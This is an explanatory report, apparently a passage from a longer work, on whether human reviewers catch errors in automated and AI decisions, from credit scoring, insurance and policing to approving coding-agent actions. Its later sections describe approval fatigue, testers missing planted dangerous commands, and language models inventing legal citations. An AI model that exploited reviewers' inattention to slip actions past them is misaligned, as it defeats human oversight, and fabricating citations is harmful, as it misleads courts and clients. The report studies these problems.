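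None of the experiments with planted errors tests what happens when errors are rare. The AI was wrong in at least 10% of cases in every experiment, and in half of the cases shown to the trainee radiologists. If rarity matters as much as the screening research suggests, the catch rates in this section are too high to expect for a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

The last mechanism is that reviewers who disagree with a machine may doubt themselves before they doubt the machine. In the heart-sound experiment, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation became less confident in those first answers as the blocks went on, although their accuracy didn't fall. Their confidence had dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI had clearly dropped only by the fourth. Both drops were small, about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and Schlicker and colleagues call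 their interpretation tentative.

In any single case, self-doubt was quite rational. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time unaided and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a heart sound is normal, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89%

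So the doctor should usually defer to the AI. But the number of disagreements should have changed the doctor's mind. The two would disagree on about 27% of sounds if the AI were that good, and on 75% if it were always wrong. A doctor who kept a tally would have had good reason to suspect the AI by the end of the last block, even without knowing any of the correct answers. The doctors judged one sound at a time, and most never noticed the problem.

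## What does the law ask of reviewers, and what do organisations provide?

Participants in most of those experiments could take their time over each case and were not penalised for disagreeing with the AI. At work, an employer decides how long a review lasts, what the reviewer sees, and what happens to reviewers who object. The law influences those choices because, in Europe, the rules on automated decisions depend partly on whether a person took part.

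### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. One of the GDPR's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

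The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA ruling, after the German company whose credit scores were at issue.

A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

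The CJEU disagreed with that last point. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender takes the final step.

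The court's main reason was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". It concerns scores that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly cover a lender that builds its own model and has its own officer approve the results. The reasoning seems to apply there too if the officer nearly always follows the model, but the court did not have to decide that.

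### The right to an explanation

People who are subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer based on the company's automated assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

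The legal blog datenschutz notizen quotes the court as requiring an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

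A lender can describe how different data would have changed a decision by running its model again, even if nobody understands the model. It could truthfully tell the refused applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 either "With no late payments, we would have approved you" or "With a debt ratio of 0.15, we would have approved you." Anyone who can run the model can verify both statements, but they would lead the applicant to do different things, and the lender chooses which one to print. A model with a thousand inputs would give the lender far more statements to choose from.

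### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human involvement in "high-risk" uses of AI, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made without it. High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs and some credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. Unusually for a statute, Article 14 names a psychological problem, automation bias, and says that overseers must be able to remain aware of it.

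Awareness is a weak remedy, since faulty advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. Article 26 of the Act adds a more practical requirement, that the organisation using the system choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could comply without ever finding out whether its reviewers notice errors. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

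Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system outside the AI Act. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that hiring software may be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision. It also interprets the Act as requiring substantive rather than procedural oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that June the EU adopted an amendment postponing them. Pala (2026), reporting for the news agency Anadolu, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products.

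Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed turning it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026), which opposes the change. Companies could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

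### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has already made this kind of change to its version of the GDPR, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations that take automated decisions must tell people about them and let them respond, ask for human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

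The new articles say that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
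- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human has to be involved for every person the organisation judges, before the decision applies to them. Spot checks are not enough because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A loan officer who approves or overturns each recommendation could therefore qualify, but a manager who compares refusal rates once a quarter could not. The system's designer doesn't count either. The draft also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

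The ICO's test is much better than asking whether a human was present, but read strictly, its requirement to understand the system's logic would disqualify every reviewer of a large neural network. The ICO probably means something looser, such as knowing which data the system uses and where it tends to fail. It does warn that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully.

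The guidance also still seems to be a draft. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish a final version that summer, but none appears to have come out by early December. A statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### What a firm gains by adding a reviewer

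These tests create an incentive. If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, and several duties fall away. Under the EU's GDPR, a lender's position is roughly this:

| Duty to the applicant | The model decides | An officer decides with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one of Article 22's three exceptions | Yes | No |
| Offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
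| Give meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes | Not clearly |
| Have a lawful ground for using the data | Yes | Yes |

This makes sense if the officer really decides, because the applicant has then already had what Article 22 is meant to secure. It works badly if the officer only appears to decide. An applicant whom a machine openly refused can demand an explanation and a second look. Someone whom a hurried officer refused on the machine's recommendation may get neither, and can't see how long the officer spent on the file. (Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, including those in which a person took part.)

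Pretending to review decisions is much cheaper than reviewing them. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Spending ten seconds on each would take 278 hours, which one employee could work in two months. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time employees.

Only 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. The ICO says many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, because the legal definition of automated decision-making covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In a government survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% said they do significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

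The ICO is too generous when it infers from these figures that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. Firms reported the figures themselves, and "some" involvement is not the legal test. The ICO's own work on recruitment, published at the same time, suggests otherwise.

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many employers had described their tools as decision support, but in practice people often had no meaningful involvement. Where employers did involve people, the ICO told them to do so consistently for every candidate at the same stage of hiring.

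The ICO doesn't say how many employers it means by "many", and this was not an audit. But these employers had volunteered to talk, and those that didn't were probably not much more careful.

Employers in this position have two lawful options, according to the legal directory Chambers. They can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, or they can redesign the process so that a person is meaningfully involved. An employer that can't afford careful review should prefer the first option, which at least gives rejected candidates a way to reach a person.

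Regulators can impose large fines for automated decisions made without human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically when it suspected fraud or when customers gave low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide annual turnover. Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says that people are now involved in such decisions, as Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. Uber doesn't say in its statement how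 these people work, and whether they make a difference depends on that.

### Why a reviewer with formal power may not use it

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human review. Several concern the machine, such as the belief that it will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Others concern the reviewer, who may not know what to do, may not be in a fit state to do it, or may have other priorities. The EDPS also says that a decision can still be automated when a human supervises the system. It wants organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. That presumption would remove most of the benefit of having a token reviewer, but the EDPS states that the document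 offers no legal interpretation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the example of Poland, where job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to object. It also says some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that advisers changed the category in about 0.6% of cases.

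Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. According to the EDPS, the employees responsible for validating the notices had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded the number of notices issued.

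People may also side with their employer even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

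The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers could intervene but had little of the information or freedom they needed. Robodebt's staff mainly lacked intentions that fit the role, through little fault of their own.

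### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

The clearest example of a review too short to work comes from American health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an article by the news organisation ProPublica, described a system called PxDx used by the insurer Cigna. The system compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

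At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches of 50. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that no patient went without care because it reviewed claims after treatment. But a patient whose claim was denied could still have to pay for the treatment.

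PxDx followed a list that people had written, so it was not a black box, and a doctor with ten minutes could have worked out exactly why it had flagged a claim. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve payment, and the patient's records held independent evidence, but the doctors did not have time to use any of this. Making a model interpretable would therefore not fix a review process like this one.

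In another American case, reviewers seem to have lacked the authority to depart from the tool's output. The insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a case manager who recommended another week would miss the target. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

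Patients who sued the company allege that more than 90% of the denials they appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, appeals give the company little feedback. If 10,000 people were denied and 0.2% appealed, the company would hear from 20 of them. It could reverse 18 of those denials and still learn nothing about the other 9,980. The reversals also wouldn't show that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

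### Spanish officials who rarely disagreed

In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the result can influence parole. Staff can depart from the system's rating. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they did so in 3.2% of cases.

This figure alone can't prove that people rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, though critics often cite it as proof, because a good reviewer of an accurate system should rarely object. The loan officer with a catch rate of 44% and a false override rate of 1% also changed 3.2% of decisions (315 of 10,000), and cut the number of errors by a quarter. The SCHUFA ruling faces the same difficulty, since a bank that almost always follows a score might be deferring blindly or might have checked each case and agreed.

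A low override rate limits how many errors staff can correct. If they change 3.2% of ratings, they can correct at most 3.2 wrong ratings in every 100. If RisCanvi were wrong about 20% of prisoners, which would not be unusual for predictions of human behaviour, staff would catch only 16% of its errors even if every change was justified. A regulator would need to know the system's error rate to tell whether 3.2% is too low, and that rate is hard to measure when staff keep the prisoners rated most dangerous in prison.

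Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system produces a risk level that affects how much protection the woman receives. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that officers kept the system's level in 95% of cases. They could raise it but not lower it. This restriction is a sensible way to limit the worst mistakes, but it means that review can't correct a level that is too high, and protection given to one woman unnecessarily may not be available to another.

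The New York Times reported in 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 women in a judicial review of killings as being at negligible or low risk. Even a fairly good tool would have rated many of the victims as low risk, because most women in the system have low ratings. Still, the officer sitting opposite the woman was best placed to notice that the rating was wrong.

A lack of training may be part of the problem. In the Basque Country, judges and police use a separate scale for severe partner violence, the EPV-R. The EDPS says that they often lacked the training to interpret its results, and that some followed the results without evaluating them critically.

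### Allegheny County, where staff overrode faulty scores

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much better results. Its staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used a model that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family.

After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. Although nobody had told staff about the fault, they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

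Staff also departed from the model's scores about a third of the time, according to researchers cited by the Associated Press in 2022. That is roughly ten times the rate in Catalan prisons. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the scores alone, its investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when staff decided.

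The most plausible explanation is that the staff had information the model lacked. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, while the model used only administrative records. A high score would look odd to staff who had taken the call and heard a neighbour complain about an untidy garden. Staff could also look through the records themselves, and they had done the same job before the model was introduced. Cigna's doctors could have obtained independent information about each patient, but nobody gave them time to look at it.

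The study shows that staff followed wrong scores less often, but not that they caught most of them or that their overrides were usually right. The county rarely learns what happened to children in families it didn't investigate, so nobody can calculate a reliable catch rate or false override rate. The errors this fault produced may also have been easier to spot than subtler ones, because a score based on garbled inputs can disagree with the rest of the file.

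### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers would be excellent reviewers of AI if time, authority and independent information were enough. When asked for legal precedents, language models sometimes invent them, complete with names, dates and quotations. Checking a legal database for a case takes a minute or two. Lawyers know how to read a judgment, can delete any citation, and are personally responsible for what they submit to the court.

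Yet lawyers keep citing cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which made the problem famous, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court cases involving material that AI made up. Early in 2025 it gained a few cases a month. By that November it listed more than 500 from around the world and was gaining several a day.

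The count is a poor measure of how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text that someone checked properly. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know where to look, and the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed. The cases do show that people can skip an easy check even when they are personally liable. A fabricated citation in the right format looks genuine, so nothing prompts a busy lawyer to look it up.

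The errors in the database came to light because courts have other reviewers who did not ask the AI for help. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and the judge's staff will often read the cases. A rejected job applicant has no comparable reviewer checking the file on their behalf.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who could once do the job may gradually lose that ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plant operators. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask that person to check that the machine does it properly. If the computer makes decisions faster or from more information than the operator can handle, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes, in a passage the EDPS quotes,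 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Bainbridge's argument is too strong for some modern uses. The Allegheny staff couldn't have recalculated a score in their heads, but they could compare it with what a caller had told them. A reviewer who has separate evidence can usefully judge whether a result is acceptable.

The essay's point about practice applies more widely, because operators who only watch a machine stop using the skills they need when it fails. This doesn't show at first, since the first operators learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors won't have had that practice. The machine also handles the routine cases, so operators have to take over in the unusual ones, which demand more skill.

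Doctors may already be losing skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done in the three months after.

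Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop reflects lost skill, then in about one patient in 17, doctors working without AI found no adenoma where they would previously have found one. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

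The study didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and the centres may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when no box on the screen marked where to look, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

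Either explanation would be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when the AI fails. AI helped doctors find more adenomas in the earlier colonoscopy trial, so a hospital has good reason to use it. But the Polish figures suggest that its doctors may perform worse without the AI than they did before the hospital bought it. The hospital would not detect such a decline from its results with the AI switched on.

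## Can a person review the work of an AI agent?

The doctors, hotline staff and loan officers discussed so far each had a single output to judge, such as a score or a recommendation. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work has much more to look at. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

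Suppose a programmer at the lender asks a coding agent to add an early-repayment option to the loan software. The agent reads the existing code, works out how the lender calculates interest, edits a dozen files, runs some tests and fixes what fails. After 200 steps it hands over 600 lines of new code. The agent may have made a bad assumption at step 12, for example about how to round interest, and relied on it ever since. If each step has a 0.1% chance of adding a mistake that the agent never fixes, about 18% of 200-step jobs will end with at least one such mistake.

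### Three places for a checkpoint

The programmer could approve every action before the agent takes it, approve only the few that might do serious damage, or examine the finished code.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is an example of the second option. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and needs approval to cross it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 crossed the boundary. At that rate, a 200-step job would need about 14 approvals.

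The times below are invented: 15 seconds to approve an ordinary action, a minute to approve one that crosses the boundary, and an hour to read 400 lines of code.

| Checkpoint | What the programmer sees | Approvals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | One command or edit at a time | 200 | 50 minutes |
| Boundary crossings | A few commands that reach outside the sandbox | 14 | 14 minutes |
| Finished work | All 600 lines, and a record of the steps | 1 | 90 minutes |

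Approving every action takes more time than the table suggests, because the agent stops each time and the programmer has to stay to approve the next step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. The programmer may still miss the rounding mistake, since a single edit rarely shows whether the whole calculation is right.

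The programmer who approves only actions that reach outside the sandbox won't see the rounding mistake, because the agent can edit the loan software inside it. This approval step protects against other harms, such as the agent sending customer data to an outside website.

The finished code is the best place to find the rounding mistake, but reviewing it can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent deleted repayment records at step 90, rejecting the code won't bring them back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop who arrives after the consequential change is not a meaningful control. The lender therefore needs both of the last two checkpoints.

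Reading everything an agent writes soon becomes impractical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 37.5 hours to read 15,000 lines, which is a full working week for most people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation".

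The programmer can also review the agent's plan before the agent starts work. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 48 participants, four ways of supervising agents that browse the web. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies were less helpful for stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

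### Approving 97% of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before most actions by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

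A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued, because most requests are harmless. When OpenAI had a separate AI agent review the 720 actions that crossed the sandbox boundary, the agent approved 713 (99%), and a careful programmer might have done the same. Similarly, the low override rate in Catalan prisons didn't prove that staff rubber-stamped the ratings.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

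Suppose one action in the lender's 200-step job is dangerous, and it is equally likely to come at any step. If the programmer has to approve all 200 steps and refuses dangerous ones at these rates, the chance of stopping it is about 8%. If the programmer gets only 14 requests and the dangerous action is among them, the chance roughly doubles to about 17%, which is still low.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the lender's programmer. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the people who already clicked fastest. Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its product. In August 2026, it made an automated check, instead of human approval, the default for new sessions on several plans. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

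Adding a person to the automated check would have helped little. The check let through 116 commands, and the testers had refused only six of them. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have refused about 16.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, though many of those rejections were probably matters of preference. Plans are good to review partly because they are short and partly because programmers know what they want better than the agent does.

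### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight:

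- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning with the agent, often by dividing the job into small pieces that they could test separately
- watching the agent work
- reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched the agents work. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and correcting an agent halfway through often didn't work. One developer said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

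Developers varied how closely they reviewed the agent's work depending on what it was for. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The developers' main difficulty was understanding code they hadn't written. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Corrections added work, because the agent might alter something else while fixing the first problem, and the developer then had to review everything again. They also found it hard to know how much to explain beforehand, since agents often missed requirements that seemed obvious to a person.

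The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and found that the code "looked legit", but reading every line is a weak check if the reader can't recognise a mistake.

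Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but they couldn't measure from interviews how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reported similar findings from 13 observations and a survey of 99 people. Experienced developers kept control through planning and supervision but did not always read the code.

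### Testing the shortcuts

Two sets of experiments tested versions of these shortcuts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

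Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing it, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers would catch twice as many defects. The code in each case was also a single function, which is far easier to review than 600 lines across a dozen files.

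*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

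In the second experiment, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced, taking between six and nine minutes on average. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the checklist may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right when one step contains a guess.

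The third experiment tested a better display, which helped people find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Does supervising agents wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is likely to get worse. They claim that the current design of agents impedes oversight and that "oversight degrades the overseer," because using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

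The claim about design starts with the programmer, who has to finish a piece of work and supervise the agent at the same time. Agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, then ask for approval at moments that suit the agent's process. Agent developers measure their agents mainly by speed and completed tasks, so they have little reason to design for the reviewer. The experiments on approvals and finished work support this claim well.

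The claim about skill applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who delegate work to agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on these people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents produce more of it.

The evidence for this is much thinner. Much of it comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, an essay-writing study that measured brain connectivity, people's own accounts of losing focus, and the interviews with 17 developers. The interview study shares an author with the position paper. None of these sources measured whether people who supervise agents for months catch fewer errors. The training loop is a plausible prediction, and the paper presents it as a potential risk.

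Some of the other evidence concerns problems that are easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, so a break might have restored their attention. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They may have been as good at programming as before but unfamiliar with that program.

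The experiment with hidden defects partly supports Mitchell and colleagues. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so losing skill would matter. But people with more experience of using agents were neither better nor worse at fixing the defects. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, which is harder to judge. That is true, but people may still get better at judging. In the hidden-defect experiment, participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed.

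### Tests, undoing and watching for trouble

People who review an agent's work have some advantages that a loan officer lacks. A programmer can write a test that calculates what a borrower should owe after repaying early and compares this with the new code's answer. The test gives the same result however tired the programmer is. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured everything the company wanted. But tests can miss requirements, as the hidden defects showed, and a programmer who doesn't think about rounding won't write a test for it.

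Other AI systems can also review code. OpenAI says that one automatically reviews every code change proposed inside the company and has caught problems serious enough to block a launch. OpenAI prioritizes avoiding false alarms over catching every defect, because a check that people find impractical won't protect them.

Many of an agent's actions are easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can restore the old code in seconds. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 200-step job would contain one or two irreversible actions. A programmer could spend ten minutes reviewing each of those and still save time compared with approving every step.

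However, someone or something has to identify those actions in advance, and people can undo a mistake only after they notice it. If the new software overcharges borrowers for six months, the lender can quickly restore the old version but still has to find and repay everyone affected.

Experienced users may therefore be right to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest in it.

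This is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that people were catching errors. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to object, so interruptions would rise even if they objected no more often than before. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt.

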